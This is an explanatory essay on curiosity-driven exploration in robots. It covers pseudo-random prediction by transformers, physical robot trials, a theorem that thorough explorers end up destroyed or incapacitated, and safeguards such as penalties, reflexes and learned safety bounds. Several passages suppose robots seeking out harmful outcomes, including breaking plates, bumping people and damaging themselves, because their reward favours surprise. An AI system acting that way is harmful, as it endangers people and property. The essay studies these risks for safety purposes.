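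A robot without memory can do no better than predict 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25, the same as for Schmidhuber's random lamp. If it remembers whether the lamp was on at the last step, its error falls only to 0.23. But the lamp is always in the opposite state from the one it was in eight steps earlier, so a robot that remembers the last eight steps can predict it perfectly.

With $m = 2^{32}$, the same rule holds at a distance of about 2 billion steps. At one step per second, the robot would have to remember what the lamp did 68 years ago, so in practice it has to work out the formula. *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (Tao, Doshi and colleagues, 2025) showed that transformers, the networks behind language models, can predict such sequences. The networks were given the numbers themselves, not just a lamp, and were tested on values of $a$ and $c$ that were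 not in the training data. When $m$ was always the same, they succeeded up to $m = 2^{32}$, and a single layer was enough for $m = 2{,}048$. When $m$ was also new, accuracy dropped sharply with fewer than three layers.

Accuracy depended on memory here too. For $m = 2{,}048$, it jumped with each doubling of the number of earlier values given to the network. In binary, the last digit of these values repeats every 2 steps, the second-to-last every 4, the third-to-last every 8 and so on, so each doubling lets the network copy one more digit.

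The networks first learned to copy sequences short enough to repeat within view. Much later, they suddenly became able to predict the longer ones. A robot rewarded for learning progress would have earned little reward from the long sequences until then, and might have abandoned them just before its predictions improved.

In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, Tao and Barkeshli (2025) then studied generators that scramble each number before showing it. Their networks could predict the output even when it was cut down to a single bit, like a lamp that is either on or off. But this took up to 5 billion pieces of training data. A robot that collected one per second would need about 158 years to collect 5 billion.

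### Giving up and going back

Curiosity-Critic subtracts an estimate of the error that will remain after training. Bhaskara and Wang point out that when the world model is limited, this estimate also includes error that a better model could remove. They consider this an efficient use of finite capacity, since it steers the agent towards what it can learn in practice.

They are right as long as the robot stays the same. A robot whose network has too few layers to learn a lamp's pseudo-random sequence gains nothing from watching it, and loses time it could spend on something learnable. Even a robot that could learn the sequence in principle has little use for it if collecting the data would take 158 years.

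The reward causes problems when the robot's learner improves. Suppose the robot has stopped visiting the wall with fine stripes, where its error and the critic's estimate are both 0.0225, and then gets a learner that can follow the stripes. Before it practises, its error is still 0.0225, so the reward is still zero and the robot has no reason to go back. If it returns by chance, its error might fall to 0.010 while the critic's estimate has only dropped to 0.015. The reward is then −0.005, so the robot gets a penalty while it is learning.

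A reward for learning progress would be positive at this point, but it can't bring the robot back to the wall either, since there is no progress to measure until the robot practises. Bhaskara and Wang's experiments do not cover this problem, because the world model's design and inputs stayed the same throughout.

An agent has reason to retry something it couldn't learn, because it may become learnable later. Schmidhuber expected some parts of the world that had seemed random to become predictable when an agent revisits them. The reward there would rise and then fall as the agent learns the new pattern. Tao and Barkeshli found that what a network learns from generators with small $m$ can transfer to generators with larger $m$, so practice on an easy problem may let an agent learn one it couldn't learn before, without new equipment.

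Thrun and Moller's robot already had a crude way of returning to neglected places, because its predicted error for them rose until it visited them again. Doubling the wait after each failure takes fewer attempts. If the robot waits one day, then two, then four, and so on, it tries again on days 1, 3, 7, 15, 31, 63, 127 and 255. At 40 attempts on each of those eight days, it makes 320 attempts in the first year, compared with 14,600 if it tried every day. If the situation becomes learnable on day 100, the robot detects this on day 127.

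The robot can skip some of these visits if it keeps its old data, which Schmidhuber recommends wherever storage allows. It can then train a new learner on recordings of some earlier bounces and test it on others. This may be enough for the striped wall, as long as the recordings show where the robot hit it. After getting a new sensor, however, the robot has to go back to the wall, because the old recordings contain no readings from that sensor.

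## 2009–2026: physical robots, damage and safeguards

Oudeyer and Kaplan warned in 2004 that a robot drawn to unpredictable situations could end up in dangerous ones, and Oudeyer and colleagues repeated the warning in 2007. Neither paper describes an accident or explains who or what would be in danger. A simulated robot that gets stuck at a wall wastes only computing time, but a physical one can also wear itself out, damage its surroundings or injure someone. None of this reduces an error-seeking robot's reward.

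### Four kinds of harm

Wasted time is the mildest harm, but it matters more for a physical robot than a simulated one. Burda and colleagues typically trained their agents on 128 copies of a game at once, and a simulation can also run faster than real time. A single robot can't run in parallel or speed up time. If it hits a wall every ten seconds for eight hours, it crashes 2,880 times and may learn nothing from most of those crashes.

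Crashes also wear out the robot, and a reward for prediction error can favour the most violent ones. At the wall with two panels, a crash at 1 m/s earns 25 times the reward of one at 0.2 m/s. The robot's kinetic energy, $\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$, grows by the same factor, from 0.2 to 5 joules for a 10-kilogram robot. Zarifis and colleagues found a similar preference for large movements in simulated arms with no wall to hit. On a physical arm, such movements would strain the motors and joints.

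The way things break is often hard to predict. Dropped plates shatter into different pieces, so dropping a plate usually produces a larger prediction error than dropping a cushion. An error-seeking robot would therefore prefer to drop the plate, because its reward doesn't account for the plate's cost.

People may be even harder to predict, because a robot cannot sense their intentions. Someone it bumps into might step back, shout or push it away. If the robot's world model predicts the next camera and microphone readings, bumping into people could earn a larger reward than bumping into a wall. The robot would not be trying to hurt anyone, but the same prediction error would earn the same reward whether the person was injured or only startled.

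### Curious robots on hardware

Trials on physical robots are rare. *Curiosity driven reinforcement learning for motion planning on humanoids* (Frank, Leitner and colleagues, 2014) cites a trial with a robot called SAIL as possibly the first. SAIL's reward was the error its perceptual model made in reconstructing what it sensed. The robot only turned its head back and forth, so it had little opportunity to hit anything.

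Frank and colleagues used an iCub, a lightweight humanoid robot whose joints are moved by cables. For every movement, the robot counted how often each result had followed. Its reward was the information gain from each new result:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, T) = \sum_j P_j \ln \frac{P_j}{T_j},$$

where $T_j$ is the estimated probability of result $j$ before the movement and $P_j$ the estimate afterwards. After three tries, a movement that always reached its target brought a reward of 0.005. One that always ended in the same wrong position brought 0.010, and one that ended in a different wrong position each time brought 0.028. All three rewards shrink with further tries.

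In the first experiment, the robot explored 81 positions of one arm and 1,296 movements between them. It made 4,000 movements in about 12 hours. It tried the few movements that ran into the limits set by its shoulder cables far more often than the rest. Some of these movements ended in different positions on different tries, although nothing around the robot had changed. Frank and colleagues warn that a controller that ignores such limits "can and will break the iCub's cables". The movements the robot tried most could therefore have disabled it, but protective software kept it intact.

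In the second experiment, the iCub stood at a table, and separate learning programs controlled its torso and each arm. The arm programs had no information about how far the torso was leaning, so its position was a hidden variable, like the type of panel in the wall. If the robot leaned forward, its hand could hit the table during a movement that had worked when it stood upright. During 18,000 movements over about 50 hours, the robot repeatedly alternated between the table and its own limits.

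Of these trials, this one came closest to the robot that runs into a wall, but the attraction faded because the reward was information gain. A reward for prediction error would have stayed high for as long as the arm's program could not sense the torso. It is also unclear how hard the robot touched the table. The protective software pushed the robot's hands away from the surface, and Frank and colleagues describe the lowest positions as within 2 centimetres of the table, so the hands may sometimes have come close without touching it.

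Two other trials involved deliberate contact with objects. In *Confidence-based progress-driven self-generated goals for skill acquisition in developmental robots* (Ngo, Luciw and colleagues, 2013), a Katana robot arm played with four coloured blocks. It looked for places where it was still unsure whether a block would stay up, and put one there to find out. Some placements were unstable, but a block that slips off a low stack does little damage. Ready-made software planned the arm's movements. The arm rarely failed to grasp a block, and when it did, the experimenters reset the scene and the learning program and let it try again.

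Hester and Stone (2017), in *Intrinsically motivated model learning for developing curious robots*, used a Nao, a small humanoid robot. It sat within reach of a cymbal and a button on its own foot, and moved two shoulder joints 8 degrees at a time. Its reward combined novelty with how much several models' predictions differed. The exploration lasted 400 steps at three steps per second, or a little over two minutes. This showed that the method runs on a physical robot, but the run was too short to reveal much about wear.

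The recent work on curious robots closest to these trials was mostly done in simulation. The robot in *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* had 16 touch sensors on its body and arm and was rewarded for unpredictable touches and sights, but it existed only in a physics simulator. *Think on your feet* (2025) describes a humanoid robot's walking controller, trained with an extra reward for joint positions the robot had seldom visited. After training, only one part of the system runs on the real robot. A robot can train this way in simulation, where falls do no damage, but if it stops exploring afterwards, it cannot use its curiosity to learn about its owner's kitchen.

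None of these trials records a physical robot caught in the wall trap, or an injury caused by one. This is only weak evidence that the trap is harmless, because the AIBO on the play mat could not walk, the Nao was sitting down, and the Sawyer arm that sought prediction error hardly touched anything. Most of the other robots used rewards that fade, and the iCub had software to protect it. The sources are also research papers, not accident records. The danger is a prediction from how the reward works, and nobody in these trials tested it by letting an error-seeking robot drive freely around a room.

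### Death in a game and damage in a room

Simulated agents sometimes seem to look after themselves. Burda and colleagues found that their curious agents avoided dying in games, although they received no penalty for it. The researchers had removed the signal that a game was over because it can reveal too much about the task. In Breakout, for example, an agent can get a high score when rewarded only for staying alive. Without the signal, death was "just another transition" to the agent. It avoided dying because death returned it to the start of the game, which it had seen many times and could predict well.

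Suppose an agent gets a reward of 0.10 per step in an unfamiliar part of a game and 0.02 per step at the familiar start. If these rewards stayed the same and each later step counted for 1 percent less than the one before, carrying on would be worth 10 and dying 2. But if each new game began in a different maze, where the agent could expect 0.15 per step, dying would be worth 15, and the agent would no longer have a reason to avoid it.

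A broken robot cannot be restarted. If it stops working completely, it collects no data about what follows the accident, so it cannot learn to avoid one. If only its arm breaks, the damage may bring a reward. For example, if the world model predicts that the hand will move 10 centimetres but the broken arm stays still, an error-seeking robot gets a reward because the prediction is wrong. A progress-seeking robot also gets one while its world model learns how the broken arm behaves.

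People can sometimes provide the restart, as Ngo and colleagues did after failed grasps, but this takes time. Thrun and Moller's simulated robot crashed 4,000 times while it learned to cross a room. If someone needed one minute to return a physical robot to the start after each crash, the restarts would take about 67 hours, even if nothing broke.

### A theorem about thorough exploration

Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes that an agent can get from any situation to any other, so it can recover from every mistake. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) dropped this assumption in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* and proved that an agent that explores thoroughly enough almost certainly ends up destroyed or incapacitated.

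"Thoroughly enough" has a precise meaning here. Let $V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})$ be the future reward that an agent with strategy $\pi$ can expect in world $\nu$ after its experiences so far, $h_{<t}$. Later rewards count for less, and the total is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let $V^*_\nu(h_{<t})$ be the most that any strategy could expect from the same point. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if

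$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \bigl[V^*_\nu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})\bigr] = 0$$

with probability 1 in every world that a computer could simulate, including worlds with randomness. In other words, the agent eventually does as well as it can from wherever it has ended up. An agent at the bottom of a pit can meet this standard if no strategy would get it out.

The proof also assumes that the real world offers no way to get nearly the maximum reward forever, which Cohen and colleagues call the "No Heaven" assumption. It then works roughly like this:

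1. Choose any sequence of actions, such as driving towards the top of a staircase and over the edge. Suppose the agent has tried it a certain number of times, perhaps never.
2. Imagine a world that is identical to the real one until the agent tries the sequence once more. From then on, it gives the maximum reward forever.
3. The agent's experience so far fits both worlds. To do as well as possible in the imagined one, it has to try the sequence again at some point.
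4. The same argument applies after every try, so the agent keeps trying the sequence for as long as it keeps getting the opportunity.
5. If each try has a probability of at least $\varepsilon$ of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving $n$ tries is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which approaches zero.

If each try carries a one-in-a-thousand risk of destruction, the agent has a 37 percent chance of surviving 1,000 tries and a 0.7 percent chance of surviving 5,000. Its chance of survival keeps falling unless it loses the opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call an agent that has lost this opportunity incapacitated, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose many abilities before it could no longer destroy itself. A robot locked in a padded cell would be an example.

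The theorem covers any event, not only the agent's destruction. An injury to a bystander, for example, must also either happen or become impossible for the agent to cause. Cohen and colleagues prove a similar result for agents that come close to the best possible reward only on average over time.

Two agents, BayesExp and Inq, explore by seeking information gain. This reward keeps them from watching a noisy television forever, but it does not protect them from destruction.

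The theorem covers only agents that pursue an outside reward, cannot rule out any computable world, and never stop exploring, so it does not show that every curious robot will destroy itself. It also gives no estimate of how long destruction will take. Cohen and colleagues give the example of an agent with a safe action that always gives a reward of 0.5 and another action that might give a reward of 1 forever from some unknown time onwards. At the start, trying the uncertain action is worth 0.5875 on average, so the agent should try it. If it tries again at step 100 and gets nothing, any further try is worth at most 0.455, so the agent does better to stop. It may then miss a large reward, so it is not asymptotically optimal. One of the three researchers faced a similar choice as a child, when he wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, though it bothered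 him not to know.

Cohen and colleagues proposed an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor, who could be a person. The more information Mentee expects to gain, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose the next actions. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor and hardly ever needs help. Leaving exploration to the mentor also protects against some dangers the mentor would not recognize, because a person may never think of trying a complicated and dangerous sequence of actions. But Mentee is only as safe as its mentor, and Cohen and colleagues tested it only in a simple simulated world.

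### Harm that a robot can learn to predict

A robot that no longer seeks out noise can still do damage, because a harmful action can have results that are easy to learn. Suppose a robot pushes cups towards the edge of a shelf and predicts whether each one will fall. At first it can only guess, so it predicts a probability of 0.5 and its squared error is 0.25. After 30 cups, it has learned how far a cup can stick out before it tips over, and the error is close to zero. A progress-seeking robot gets the same reward for this improvement whether the cups are plastic or china.

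The Katana arm learned something similar about stacking blocks. The table compares what the two kinds of robot would do in four situations, assuming nothing else offers a larger reward.

| Activity | Error-seeking robot | Progress-seeking robot | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching a curtain in the draught | Continues | Soon stops | Wasted time |
| Hitting the wall with two panels | Continues | Stops after some crashes | Wear and dents |
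| Pushing cups off a shelf | Stops once it can predict the fall | Stops once it can predict the fall | Broken cups |
| Opening and closing a drawer | Stops once it can predict the drawer | Stops once it can predict the drawer | Very little |

Rewarding progress still makes the robot safer, since it crashes into the wall far less often, but even the first crash may kill a person or break a china cup.

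### Penalties and speed limits

The simplest safeguard is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the robot causes harm:

$$r_t = e_t - \lambda c_t,$$

where $e_t$ is the prediction error, $c_t$ measures the harm and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. A badly chosen penalty can make things worse. At the wall with two panels, a crash at speed $v$ brings a reward of $0.0225\,v^2$. If every crash costs 0.01, a gentle tap at 0.2 m/s leaves the robot with $-0.0091$, but a crash at 1 m/s still leaves it with 0.0125. The penalty discourages only crashes slower than about 0.67 m/s, so the robot learns to hit the wall hard or not at all.

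A penalty of $0.03\,v^2$ would exceed the reward for crashing at every speed. But if one type of panel returned 0.1 of the robot's speed and the other 0.9, the reward would be $0.16\,v^2$, which is more than the penalty. The engineer therefore has to know how unpredictable the world is before choosing the penalty coefficient $\lambda$, although the robot's job is to find this out.

A penalty also cannot prevent the first accident, because the robot has to experience some harm before it can learn to avoid it. Thrun and Moller's robot had a drive to avoid collisions and still crashed in more than a quarter of its runs. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) points out that methods that include the cost of harm in the learning objective aim for a safe robot at the end of training but do not guarantee safety during it. This is a problem for a robot that is supposed to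 keep learning all its life, because its training never ends.

A limit on speed or force works from the first action and requires no learning. If the motors cannot drive a 10-kilogram robot faster than 0.2 m/s, it can never hit anything with more than 0.2 joules of kinetic energy. The limit also reduces the reward for hitting a wall, so other activities become more rewarding by comparison.

However, a gentle push can knock a vase off a table. In an experiment by Shinde and colleagues, a robot arm that moved in steps of only 1 centimetre still toppled the cans in its way when a simple program steered it straight towards its goal. Low limits also prevent a robot from learning anything that requires speed or strength, such as throwing a ball or opening a heavy door.

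### Reflexes

The iCub's protective software, called MoBeE, let the robot attempt dangerous movements without completing them. It contains a geometric model of the robot, which it updates continuously from the positions of the motors. When part of the model gets too close to an obstacle, another body part or the limit of a joint or cable, the software computes an imaginary force that pushes the robot away. The robot then moves according to

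$$M\ddot q + C\dot q + K(q - q^*) = \sum_i f_i .$$

Here $q$ is the robot's current position and $q^*$ is the target position set by the learning program. The $K$ term pulls the robot towards $q^*$ like a spring, the $C$ term slows the movement, and $M$ is the robot's mass. The forces $f_i$ push the robot away from danger. If the learning program sets a target for the hand below the tabletop, the hand stops above the table, where these forces balance the pull towards the target.

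Because this happens at every moment of the movement, the learning program can try things without first checking whether they are safe, and it needs no information about cables or collisions. But the software can only keep the robot away from obstacles in its model. If a cat jumps onto the table and nothing adds it to the model, no force pushes the hand away from the cat.

The reflexes also do not remove the attraction to dangerous movements. When they deflect the iCub's arm, it misses its target, and such unexpected results bring the largest rewards, which is why the robot spent so much time at its limits. With information gain as the reward, it eventually moves on. A robot rewarded for prediction error could stay there forever if its reflexes deflected it unpredictably, avoiding damage but not learning anything.

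After exploring, the iCub can use what it has learned to avoid the unpredictable places that attracted it. Frank and colleagues explain that if someone removes the curiosity reward and gives the robot a goal, it plans a route around movements with unreliable results.

### Learned safety bounds

A robot can also learn where the danger is if it gets some warning before harm occurs. Shinde and colleagues developed S.S. Explorer to do this. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts a value, such as how far an object will tilt if the robot pushes it, for places the robot has not visited. The Gaussian process also estimates how uncertain each prediction is.

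The robot treats an action as safe only if a pessimistic prediction stays below a fixed limit. In simplified form, the condition is

$$\mu + \beta\sigma \le q_T,$$

where $\mu$ is the predicted tilt, $\sigma$ its uncertainty, $\beta$ the degree of caution and $q_T$ the limit. Suppose the limit is 18 degrees and $\beta$ is 2. A predicted tilt of 10 degrees with an uncertainty of 3 gives 16, so the robot may go ahead. With an uncertainty of 5, the result is 20, and the robot first has to gather more information from safer positions.

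The strictest version of the method also checks that the robot can reach the new position and return without leaving the safe area, even if some of its movements go wrong. An earlier method, which Shinde and colleagues used for comparison, assumes that every movement goes as planned. The table shows how often each method reached its goal safely in simulation and how often it exceeded the safety limit.

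| Simulated test | Goal reached, earlier method | Goal reached, S.S. Explorer | Limit exceeded, earlier method | Limit exceeded, S.S. Explorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot on a grid, 80 runs | 35% | 100% | 65% | 0% |
| Robot with continuously varying movements, 425 runs | 42% | 70% | 50% | 7% |
| Arm among objects of unknown weight, 55 runs | 36% | 76–82% | 51% | 0–4% |

The grid was a hard test because the robot moved in the intended direction only 35 percent of the time. In the second test, Shinde and colleagues also tried a version that gradually became less cautious whenever it found no safe way forward. It reached the goal in 88 percent of runs but exceeded the limit in 10 percent.

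They then tried the method on a physical Franka arm with a spatula attached. The arm had to cross a table between Pringles cans that looked alike but contained different amounts of rock and foam, so their weight was hidden. In two arrangements of the cans, one harder than the other, the arm reached the far side without tilting any can too far. This shows the method can run on real hardware, but two arrangements are too few to estimate how often it would fail. They compared it on the physical arm only with the program that went straight for the goal and ignored the cans, which is much easier to beat than the earlier method from the simulations.

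The bounds also depend on assumptions that a kitchen may not satisfy. The robot has to start somewhere safe, know its own position and the positions of all the objects, and know roughly how random its movements are. Danger has to increase gradually from place to place, so that a measurement in one place helps predict the danger nearby. The version for objects ignores collisions between them, so it would not predict that a falling can might knock over another. It also cannot guarantee a safe way back, because objects may move into the robot's path. The calculations slow down as data accumulates, since ten times as many measurements can require a thousand times as much computation.

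S.S. Explorer takes its exploration targets from a separate algorithm, which does not itself have to be safe, and looks for a safe way to reach them. A curiosity reward could supply the targets, but Shinde and colleagues did not test this. The robot would also need a suitable warning for each kind of harm. A can tilts before it falls, so the robot can measure how close the can is to falling and stop pushing, but a wine glass in the robot's grip may crack without any such warning.
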